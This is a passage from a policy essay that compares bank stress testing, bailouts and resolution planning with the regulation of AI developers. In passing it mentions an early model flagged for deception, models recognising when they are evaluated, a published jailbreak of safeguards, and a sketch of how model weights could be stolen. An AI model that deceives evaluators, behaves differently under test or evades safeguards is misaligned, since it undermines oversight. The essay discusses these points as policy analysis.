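If risk-weighted assets stay at 60, the ratio falls by 3 percentage points to 7%. The bank survives because this is above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

In the United States, the result also determines how much capital the bank needs today. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the bank's stress capital buffer equals the projected fall in its ratio plus a year's dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the invented bank plans to pay dividends of 0.3, or half a percentage point, its buffer is 3.5% and its total requirement is 8%. The bank has 10%, so it doesn't need to do anything. If its ratio later dropped below 8%, it would face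 limits on dividends and bonuses.

### Why publishing the results calmed markets in 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks were in danger. Many of the banks could not give credible answers about their mortgage losses, so investors assumed the worst, Michael Barr recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was then at the Treasury, which worked with the Federal Reserve to test 19 large institutions. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described it as a "what-if" exercise and not a test of solvency, since all 19 already met the legal standards, according to a Federal Reserve statement.

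On 7 May the supervisors published the results for each bank and told ten of the 19 to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine got the money from private investors within six months. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took government money. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Publishing the results could easily have scared off lenders, who normally have reason to leave a bank that is billions of dollars short. But the Treasury had promised to provide capital to banks that needed it until they could raise their own (Federal Reserve, 2009), and the FDIC was guaranteeing bank debt, so lenders to the ten weak banks had less to fear from the bad news. The good news about the other nine was believable because the supervisors had shown that they would publish bad news too. It is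 hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the test, because the guarantees and public money were also calming investors.

A bad test result for an unreleased AI model cannot start a run. The developer can delay the release for six months, whereas a bank has to open the next morning. In that respect, AI testing needs a public backstop less than bank testing does. But if the model is already in use, publishing a weakness may help attackers before the developer has fixed it. The government also can't supply a missing safeguard the way the Treasury could supply missing capital to a bank.

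### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always passed

The United States had tried to base capital requirements on a stress test before the 2009 exercise. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design such a test, which took almost ten years. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company able to pass it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

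Both companies passed the stress test in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. These mortgages made up about three-quarters of the companies' business and accounted for most of their losses.

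OFHEO fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards changed a great deal after that. The model also left out borrowers' credit scores and whether they had documented their income. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times the forecast. OFHEO may have left the model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish the whole model, down to the individual parameters, so any important change meant a slow administrative process.

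The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO based it on the worst regional losses it could find, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario but by 18% in the real crisis. In the scenario, they also rose for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default.

Frame and his colleagues then calculated that, with regular updates and the missing information about borrowers, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If OFHEO had also used the house prices that actually followed, the test would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. But nobody in 2006 could have known how far prices would fall. The failure to update the model is harder to excuse than the choice of too mild a scenario. Frame and his colleagues accept that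 a scenario may reasonably be milder than the next disaster, because a test that no disaster could ever exceed would require too much capital.

OFHEO also counted only the mortgages the companies already held on the day of the test. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, regulators had considered including future loans, but they would have had to guess how many there would be and how risky they would be.

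A pre-release test of an AI model can go wrong in the same way. If the developer tests the model with certain tools and safeguards, then gives it access to email, payments or other companies' software after release, the test result no longer describes the product in use. A tester could guess at future uses, which OFHEO declined to do, but requiring a new test whenever the model gets significantly more power to act would be more reliable.

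### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the collapse. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the unrealised losses on its largest group of bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. When it sold other bonds at a loss and tried to raise money, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and asked for about $100 billion the next.

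Taking the test earlier might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years combined a recession with falling interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable. A test can therefore be severe in most respects and still miss the danger that matters to a particular bank.

The bank did have its own model of how rising interest rates would affect it, and in 2022 that model showed that the bank had exceeded its risk limit. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which brought the result within the limit but left the risk unchanged. An AI developer could do something similar by changing its definition of a dangerous capability after an AI model met it.

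The Levy Economics Institute argues that the American test still neglects high interest rates. Supervisors count the extra income that banks earn from higher rates but only part of the fall in bond values. Their scenarios also exclude a recession in which rates stay high to fight inflation.

### The American test in 2026

The 2026 scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in these conditions. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, and every bank would stay above the minimum.

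This fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since at least 2020, compared with 2.8 points in 2024. The Federal Reserve's models projected larger loan losses than the year before, but much more interest income. The test also included ten smaller banks that had not taken part in 2025, so its results are not fully comparable with that year's.

Stress buffers were frozen, so the results had no effect on the banks' capital requirements. Barr voted against the freeze and wanted the requirements to reflect the banks' latest risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

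The freeze was part of a dispute about secrecy. Bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to ask for comments on its scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging begins in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Banks with large trading businesses will also face two versions of a sudden market shock, and the worse result will count.

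Averaging results across years delays increases in a bank's buffer as well as decreases. If the results imply a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, the buffer in the second year will be 4% rather than 5%.

Barr cast the only vote against. In an earlier dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) calculated that three of the proposed new models would have raised projected capital ratios in 2024 or 2025 by about one percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve replied that a new model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates. Barr also expected comments to push requirements down over time, since banks would object to assumptions that were too harsh but not to those that were too lenient.

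The banks are right that a secret model can contain mistakes, and that a bank cannot challenge a capital requirement if it does not know how officials calculated it. But OFHEO's experience shows that publishing every parameter can make a test slow to change, and AI tests would go out of date much sooner than a model of mortgage defaults.

### How AI evaluations compare

Developers usually publish the results of their pre-release tests in a system card, a document that describes what a model can do and how it behaved during testing. Most of these tests check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards prevent it from doing so.

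| | American bank stress test | AI evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario? | The Federal Reserve | Mostly the developer |
| Who runs the test? | The Federal Reserve, with data from the banks | The developer, with outside testers it invites |
| What counts as failing? | A capital ratio below a legal minimum | Usually a threshold in the developer's own safety policy |
| What must follow? | A capital requirement based on the result | Mostly what the developer has promised to do |

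In the 2009 stress test, the banks supplied many of the loss estimates themselves, but the test was still credible because supervisors examined their data and assumptions. AI developers could also run many of their own tests if an independent body could inspect the full records and repeat a sample. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, but mostly by agreement with the developer. An outside tester with no right to inspect depends on the developer's cooperation, which gives it the same conflict of interest as the old credit rating agencies.

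The third and fourth rows matter more, as the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows. Anthropic's system card reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. It also could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. These were sensible responses, but Anthropic had set the threshold, interpreted the evidence and chosen the remedy. A bank that falls below its capital requirement has much less discretion. Laws that require testing can reduce this difference only if they also specify what must happen after a bad result.

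Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for more protection, which is a good rule for regulators to copy. A missing number in banking is usually a paperwork problem, but the evidence in AI testing is often unclear because nobody can safely check whether a novice could really make the weapon. A rule that required proof of danger might therefore never apply.

### Estimating the harm if safeguards fail

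A bank stress test goes further than most AI evaluations because it estimates how much the bank would lose in a given scenario. Mehta's weighted hours of testing, for example, do not measure how much damage a model's faults could do.

An invented example shows what an AI stress test might add. Suppose 200 people a year try to shut down a hospital's computers. Without help from an AI model, 1% would succeed, and with full help, 10% would. The model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting any help.

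| | Attackers who get help | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards stop 90% | 20 | 3.8 |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 2 | about 2.2 |
| Someone publishes a way round the safeguards | 200 | 20 |

The last row corresponds to the recession. This scenario is plausible because Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to defeat. Improving the safeguards from 90% to 99% nearly eliminates the extra attacks in normal times but makes no difference in the stressed case. To reduce the stressed figure of 20, the developer would have to make the model itself less useful to attackers, or hospitals would have to strengthen their defences. A regulator could set a limit on that figure and prohibit release until the developer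 met it.

Estimates of the harm an AI model could cause would be far less reliable than a bank's projected losses. Supervisors have decades of loan records, but nobody knows how many people would attempt a rare kind of attack or how much a new model would help them. A range would reflect this uncertainty better than a single figure. Even a rough range could show which assumption affects the estimate most, something a high refusal rate alone cannot show.

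### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test covers only scenarios that somebody thought of. A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators began to require these reverse tests after the 2008 crisis.

The invented bank would fail its test if its capital fell below 2.7, which is a ratio of 4.5%. It starts with 6 and earns 1.8, so it can lose up to 5.1. One way to lose that much is a recession in which 3% of its mortgages and nearly 10% of its business loans become worthless. Another starts with a rise in interest rates, which might cut the value of the bank's government bonds by 15%. Depositors who then withdrew their money could force it to sell all 20 of them at a loss of 3. It would need to lose only another 2.1 on its loans, well below the 3.6 in the original scenario. The standard rules give those bonds a risk weight of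 zero, so someone looking for the bank's riskiest assets might never have considered them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have found a similar route to failure by asking what would leave the bank unable to repay its depositors.

An AI developer might start by supposing that criminals are running a stolen copy of its most capable model, then ask what must have happened just before that. Someone must have reached the files, copied a very large amount of data and avoided an alarm. The developer would then look for one event that could make all of those steps possible. If the same administrator account can open the files and switch off the alarm, two safeguards that look separate depend on one password. The developer can fix this without knowing whether the thief would be a foreign government, a dishonest employee or an AI agent.

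The method suits AI because a new model might cause harm in too many ways to list, while the worst outcomes are fewer and easier to describe. A developer could start from a long power cut or an engineered epidemic and work back to how a model might cause it. But the developer cannot work back from a disaster that nobody has imagined, and may miss some causes of those it does consider. The method also doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is, so it is better for finding weak points than for setting a fee or a capital requirement.

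### When firms prepare for the test

Banks have learned to improve their stress test results without reducing their risk. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn the contracts would have become too expensive to renew, so the protection would have disappeared when the banks needed it. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

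Barr compares fully disclosing the stress-test models to handing out exam questions in advance, and warns that banks would move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. If many banks did this, they would all be exposed to the same error. AI developers could likewise train their models on published test questions, which could raise the scores without making the models safer in other situations. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the results and the dangers it tests for, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them often.

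The largest difference between the two kinds of test is that an AI model, unlike a loan book, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models can often recognise a test.

Penalties also give firms a stronger reason to manipulate a test, so Barr would separate stress tests from capital requirements and raise the ordinary requirements to make up the difference. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and run several at once. The Federal Reserve has run scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including one that combined recession with inflation and another in which large financial firms outside banking failed. But under Barr's proposal, requirements would fit each bank less closely.

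Removing all consequences from AI tests would repeat the pre-2008 mistake of recording problems without acting on them. A regulator could instead use a small set of fixed tests to decide whether a developer may release a model, and a changing set of exploratory tests to look for new dangers. The regulator would investigate any bad exploratory result and, if the danger proved real, add a fixed test for it. Developers would still try to pass the fixed tests with as little effort as possible, but they would have less reason to hide exploratory results.

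### Testing banks against AI turmoil

In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test based on turmoil caused by AI, though it would not test any AI models. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), this was one of several options for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, and it had made no decision. Such an exercise examines how banks, insurers and investment funds would affect one another in a crisis. The American test instead estimates each bank's losses without counting the further damage if several large banks were in trouble at once.

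The Bank's current exercise covers private markets, such as loans made by investment funds, and is due to finish in 2027. Its scenario already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. Since the exercise began, officials have become more worried about cyberattacks on financial firms and about trading agents that all react to a shock in the same way.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates that similar behaviour among AI-driven investors could make extreme market losses 18% to 54% larger. A shock that would otherwise cut prices by 10% would then cut them by about 12% to 15%. The estimate is uncertain because Meng and Chen infer the spread of AI partly from how similar American investors' holdings became between 2013 and 2024, and holdings can become similar for other reasons.

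The Bank could use such a test to learn whether financial firms would survive the turmoil, but not whether a developer should release a particular model.

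## Are AI companies too big to fail?

A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. In banking, that expectation encourages risk-taking even when no bank needs help. No government has promised to rescue an AI company, and the White House has publicly ruled out a rescue, but investors may still doubt that it would refuse. A government that depends on a developer's models may also find it hard to restrain the developer, even if the company never needs a rescue.

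### How an expected rescue rewards risk

Suppose a large bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its bondholders would lose 40% of their money if it did. They will want about 0.8% a year in extra interest to cover the risk. If they think there is a 75% chance that the government would pay them in full, they will need only 0.2%.

| Extra interest the bank pays | No rescue expected | 75% chance of rescue |
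|---|---|---|
| With a 2% chance of failure | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| With a 4% chance of failure | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Price of doubling the risk | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The expected rescue saves the bank $3 billion a year on $500 billion of bonds. A small bank gets no such discount because investors think the government would let it fail, so it can borrow more cheaply by growing or merging. The large bank also pays much less for taking extra risk, as the last row shows. Shareholders may lose nearly everything in the rescue, but they profit from the cheap debt until then.

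Banks can also make a rescue more likely by failing together. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer analysed this in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). If one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, and the government can let its owners lose their money. If most banks fail at once, few buyers are left, so the government has to help.

For example, two banks can each lend to property developers or to shipping companies. Each industry independently has a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, and its collapse ruins any bank that lent to it. A rescue leaves each bank's owners with 5 if both banks fail. If only one fails, the other earns 2 by buying it cheaply. When the banks choose different industries, both fail in only 1% of years, so the chance of a rescue is worth 0.05 to each bank's owners and the chance to buy the rival is worth 0.18, for a total of 0.23. When they choose the same industry, they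 fail together in 10% of years, and the chance of a rescue is worth 0.5. Each bank therefore does better by copying the other, although this makes a double failure ten times as likely.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) reaches a similar result for help that a government cannot aim at one firm. A central bank can cut interest rates to support struggling banks, but the cut affects the whole economy, so it is worth making only when many banks are in trouble. A bank that relies on short-term debt while its rivals are cautious will fail alone and get no help. If its rivals rely on short-term debt too, help is likely, and a cautious bank would give up profit to guard against a danger that the central bank will probably remove.

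### Did reform end the subsidy?

After 2008 the G20 governments agreed on reforms to make the largest banks less likely to fail and easier to close. The Financial Stability Board (2021) found that the reforms had made banks more resilient, and that measures of systemic risk and moral hazard had "moved in the right direction". But according to *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the board's 2020 draft found that the biggest banks' subsidy, in the form of lower borrowing costs, had shrunk since the reforms but was still about as large as before the crisis.

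Such comparisons are difficult because the value of an expected rescue depends on how likely the bank is to need one. In calm years even a firm guarantee saves a bank little. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) therefore compared the largest American banks before and after the crisis at the same risk of insolvency. The premium these banks paid over a safe borrower's rate when borrowing in the market was roughly 170% higher after the crisis, so a bank that once paid an extra half a percentage point would now pay about 1.35 points. They concluded that bondholders had come to expect much larger losses if one of these banks got into trouble.

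Acharya and Anginer tested whether a firm's borrowing costs rise when it becomes riskier. Before the American reforms took effect, these costs rose less with risk for large financial firms than for small ones, as in the table above. After 2012 that difference disappeared.

These studies are good evidence that investors changed their minds, but they cannot show that the investors are right. The Financial Stability Board acknowledged that few banks had gone through the new procedures, so its evaluation relied on indirect evidence. In EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Darrell Duffie also questioned whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses on bondholders when a giant bank was failing.

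### Credit Suisse

The main new procedure is bail-in, which makes bondholders, instead of taxpayers, pay for a rescue. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 owes 84 to depositors and 10 to long-term bondholders, and has capital of 6. It then loses 8. Its assets of 92 no longer cover its debts of 94, so it is insolvent. The authorities cancel the old shares and convert the bonds into new shares. The bank now owes 84 and has capital of 8. The bondholders have exchanged a claim of 10 for shares worth about 8, while depositors lose nothing and the bank stays open.

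Swiss authorities had prepared a plan of this kind for Credit Suisse, which came close to collapse in March 2023 as customers withdrew their money. Instead of using it, they arranged a sale to the bank's rival UBS. The central bank provided large emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Shareholders received 3 billion francs. The authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of a riskier kind of bond but spared the ordinary bail-in bonds. According to an opinion article, American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, officials feared that wiping out the bondholders could start a panic in world markets.

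UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it, but taxpayers had carried the risk until then. Switzerland was left with one giant bank instead of two. The episode suggests that officials may abandon a prepared plan when they fear the consequences. It does not contradict the findings of Berndt and colleagues, because they studied American banks.

### A surcharge and a plan for failure

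Regulators can reduce the chance that a giant bank fails, or the damage if it does. The capital surcharge on the largest banks aims at the first. As Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains, it rests on the expected harm from a bank's failure:

probability of failure × harm if the bank fails

The surcharge should bring a giant bank's expected harm, its chance of failure multiplied by the harm its failure would do, down to the level of an ordinary large bank. If its failure would do five times as much harm, it should be one fifth as likely to fail. If every extra 1.5 percentage points of capital halves the chance of failure, the giant bank would need about 3.5 points more than the ordinary one. On the same assumption, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge of 4.5 points cuts its chance of failure to one eighth of what it would be without the surcharge.

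The surcharge may soon shrink. One of the March 2026 US proposals would change how regulators calculate it, lowering the largest banks' capital requirements by 3.8%, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

The formula is a sensible target for AI too. A model that could do 100 times as much harm as another should be 100 times less likely to do it. But AI has nothing like the long records of bank losses, so a regulator could state the target but not confirm that a developer had met it.

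Resolution plans are meant to limit the damage, the second part of the formula. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes the two American arrangements. The largest banks must explain in living wills how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. If bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the FDIC can take over the bank and wind it up through a procedure called orderly liquidation.

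A living will can also affect a bank while it is healthy. In December 2016 American regulators barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies until it corrected its plan. However, American Banker notes that regulators found shortcomings in the plans of four of the five largest American banks.

### The AI bailout debate

The debate over whether AI companies are too big to fail began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's investments. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for spending on chips, and Friar answered "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. She soon withdrew the word "backstop", saying it had "muddied the point".

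Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

In a podcast released the same day, Altman said he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort" for AI, which added to the confusion. He later explained that he meant catastrophes that only a government could handle, such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Helping the victims of an attack is different from rescuing OpenAI's investors, but the two overlap if the state pays for harm that OpenAI would otherwise have to pay for.

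David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He wrote that America had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place (Gill, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). Officials told reporters they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

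Weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* interprets this as a hint that the industry may ask for help. Sacks could also have simply been arguing for policies that favour AI, but an investor who believed him would have reason to think the government might intervene in a crash.

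In the summer of 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He thought the industry had grown large enough for policymakers to discuss its effect on the whole economy, though he was not predicting a collapse. The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* put the big technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. The Bank of England's broader estimate is over $4 trillion. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), five companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026 alone.

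In late October, 13 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or the financial firms exposed to them. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the resolution opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and capital injections, and would send failed AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy. Democrats won both chambers of Congress a few days later, which puts Waters in line to chair the House committee that oversees finance. The resolution will lapse in January unless its supporters introduce it again.

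Senator Adam Schiff (2026) joined them on 19 November, urging Congress to make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers will not fund a bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relays a report that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution.

Neither resolution would bind anyone. Even a binding promise is hard to keep, because the people who make it do not yet face the crash. Since 2010 the law has also barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to rescue a single failing company, but it can still lend through broad programmes, as it did in 2020. An AI company would therefore find it harder to get help if it failed alone than if it failed with the rest of its industry, which is the incentive Acharya and Yorulmazer warned about.

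### Why a bailout may be unlikely

Sacks's argument works well if one developer fails alone. Its customers could move to a rival, which might also buy its data centres and hire its staff. The argument is weaker if several developers fail together because demand for AI is lower than they all expected. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail alone, because it has deals with so many other companies and because investors treat it as a symbol of the whole industry.

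The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies are not like banks and that the effects of their collapse would spread less. The economist Jason Furman has also said that AI companies are not banks. Households and firms keep the money for wages and rent in bank accounts, so a bank's failure can stop them from making payments. Lenders to a failed AI developer may lose a great deal, but few of them would have planned to spend that money right away.

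However, a government might refuse to rescue a developer and still rescue its lenders. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in June 2026 that AI companies borrow from private credit funds, which borrow from banks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If the lenders expect help, they can offer developers lower interest rates, so developers benefit even if the government would not rescue them. This indirect benefit justifies the House resolution's coverage of financial firms.

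Leicht argues that a bailout of OpenAI is unlikely. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their stock market value. The American carmakers rescued in 2009 employed many people in politically important states, while OpenAI employs comparatively few, mostly in California. Lockheed got help in 1971 because the armed forces needed it, but an AI crash would itself make people doubt AI's importance. Other companies could also reuse the chips and data centres, much of the promised spending has not happened yet, and AI is unpopular.

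These are good reasons to doubt a large cash rescue, but a government can also help a company less visibly, through cheap loans or generous contracts. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that federal investments, tax credits and government purchases already amount to a bailout. That stretches the meaning of "bailout", because a subsidy to a growing company does not save it from collapse. Still, investors may reasonably expect a government that already supports the industry to keep supporting it in a downturn.

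If investors expected a rescue, AI companies' borrowing costs would rise little as the companies took more risk. The Next Web reports that the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt reached a record after the chipmaker made $750 billion of AI deals. This suggests that lenders do not regard even Nvidia as fully protected, though it is only one company and training models is not its main business.

### Would an expected rescue make developers less careful?

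In the earlier example, owners with $50 billion at stake decline a $3 billion precaution that would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If they thought the government would probably save their company, they would gain even less from the precaution, but they would decline it either way.

The owners of a company worth $700 billion would take the precaution, because it saves them $3.5 billion a year. If they thought there was a one-in-five chance that the government would protect their shares, the saving would fall to $2.8 billion and they would decline. Expecting a rescue therefore reduces caution most at companies with a lot to lose, which are also the ones a government is most likely to rescue. The effect depends on the terms of the rescue, because the owners would still have the full $700 billion at stake if the government protected lenders but wiped out shareholders.

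Trout thinks developers can count on help after a catastrophe only if it is large enough to demand an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to lose. Trout regards the first condition as met, given the harms that experts warn of, and the second as increasingly likely to be met, since administrations of both American parties have come to see AI as critical to security and the economy.

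Instead of helping the company, a government might send its own specialists to restore hospital computers, or pay the victims directly. If it did not bill the developer afterwards, these costs would remain externalities. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 suggests that unreimbursed help of this kind was limited, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services.

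Trout also points out that a catastrophe may provoke punishment instead of a bailout. Regulators and the public turned against American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. A developer that expects such a reaction has less reason to count on a rescue.

A government can punish an industry and rescue a company at the same time. In 2012 Japan put 1 trillion yen into Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, and took control of it. Tokyo needed Tepco's electricity, and victims needed the company to survive long enough to compensate them. An AI developer whose models ran hospitals and tax offices might also need rescuing.

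### A government that depends on a developer

The government's dependence on a developer may be a greater danger than the hope of a bailout, because it can weaken regulation even while the company is solvent and before any catastrophe. Suppose a regulator finds a flaw in a widely used model that creates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe before the developer can fix it. Suspending the model would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. But if hospitals and government offices have no alternative and would lose $20 billion during a suspension, the regulator has a strong reason to leave the model running. The regulator could justify suspending it if they could switch to another supplier for $2 billion.

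An AI regulator could have to choose between enforcing a rule and protecting everyone who depends on the company that broke it. American authorities faced the same choice with HSBC, which admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. They collected $1.9 billion but did not prosecute the bank. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors partly because they feared that criminal charges would harm the financial system. The HSBC case concerned a past crime, whereas an AI regulator might be dealing with a continuing danger.

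Leicht describes how AI companies could become too big to fail without any bailout. Developers want easier permits, energy for data centres and favourable rules on the use of data. The more the stock market, foreign governments and large companies depend on OpenAI, the harder it becomes politically to withdraw that support. Leicht does not oppose the support in general and thinks Western countries need to stay at the frontier of AI. But the same dependence would make it harder to order a developer to stop training a dangerous model.

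Developers can also depend on governments. A government that buys a lot from a developer can put safety conditions in its contracts, but it loses that bargaining power if it cannot switch to another developer.

Rules that keep alternatives available therefore also improve safety. If customers could easily switch to another supplier, as Mendonca and Baily propose, a regulator could turn off a dangerous model with less disruption. This works only if the other supplier's model does not have the same flaw.

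### What a resolution plan for a developer would need

The House resolution relies on ordinary bankruptcy, which in America takes two main forms. Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that a company can keep operating under Chapter 11 while it reorganises its debts, whereas Chapter 7 generally means selling its assets to repay creditors. Both are designed mainly to settle debts. An AI developer's most valuable assets would include its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards.

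A plan for such a company would have to cover more than a bank's living will does.

| | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Services people rely on | Keep accounts and payments open | Move customers to another supplier, or keep the model running until they can move |
| Main assets | Sell loans and branches for a good price | Sell weights only to a buyer able to protect them, or delete them |
| Money for the wind-down | Bonds that turn into capital | A reserve for security, monitoring and staff |
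| Unfinished business | Close out trades with other firms | Stop training runs and shut down agents |

Selling the model is the hardest part. Suppose one bidder offers $30 billion and plans to cut the model's safeguards, while another offers $20 billion and would keep them. Creditors would normally want the first offer, since taking the second would cost them $10 billion. The government can already block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but that power does not cover a careless American buyer. A regulator would need the power to reject buyers, and lenders would need to know about this power in advance so they could account for it when setting interest rates.

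American bankruptcy law already makes some allowance for sensitive assets. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the risks to their privacy, and a nonprofit led by one of the company's founders bought the business for $305 million. A court could get similar advice on a dangerous model, but the adviser would have to act faster, because a thief only needs to copy the weights once.

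The weights also need protection before any sale. Security engineers may leave when their shares become worthless, and a cloud provider may stop serving a customer that cannot pay. If guarding and monitoring the models cost $100 million a month and the sale took a year, the developer would need $1.2 billion that creditors could not claim. Setting aside that amount is much more realistic than holding a reserve large enough to pay for a catastrophe.

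The plan would also need a list of every copy of the weights, including those on cloud providers' computers, and of every unreleased model. An unreleased model might be worth little in bankruptcy because it has no customers, yet still be the most dangerous thing the company owns. Regulators could rehearse the plan while the company was healthy and limit its growth if the plan did not work, as they did with Wells Fargo. They could use most of the same arrangements to suspend a solvent developer's model. But no plan can recover weights that the developer has already published.

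## Who would supervise AI developers as banks are supervised?

No government yet supervises AI developers as closely as it supervises large banks. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand documents, test models and fine their developers, but its officials do not work inside the companies. Proposals for closer supervision differ on which companies to supervise and whether the supervisor should be a government agency or an industry body.

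### What bank supervisors do

A capital ratio shows little about how a bank makes decisions, so supervisors also inspect banks in person. At the largest American banks, federal examiners work on site all year. They read board papers, sample loan files and question traders, and they can object to a practice they consider unsafe even if it breaks no specific rule. They also grade each bank, partly on the quality of its management.

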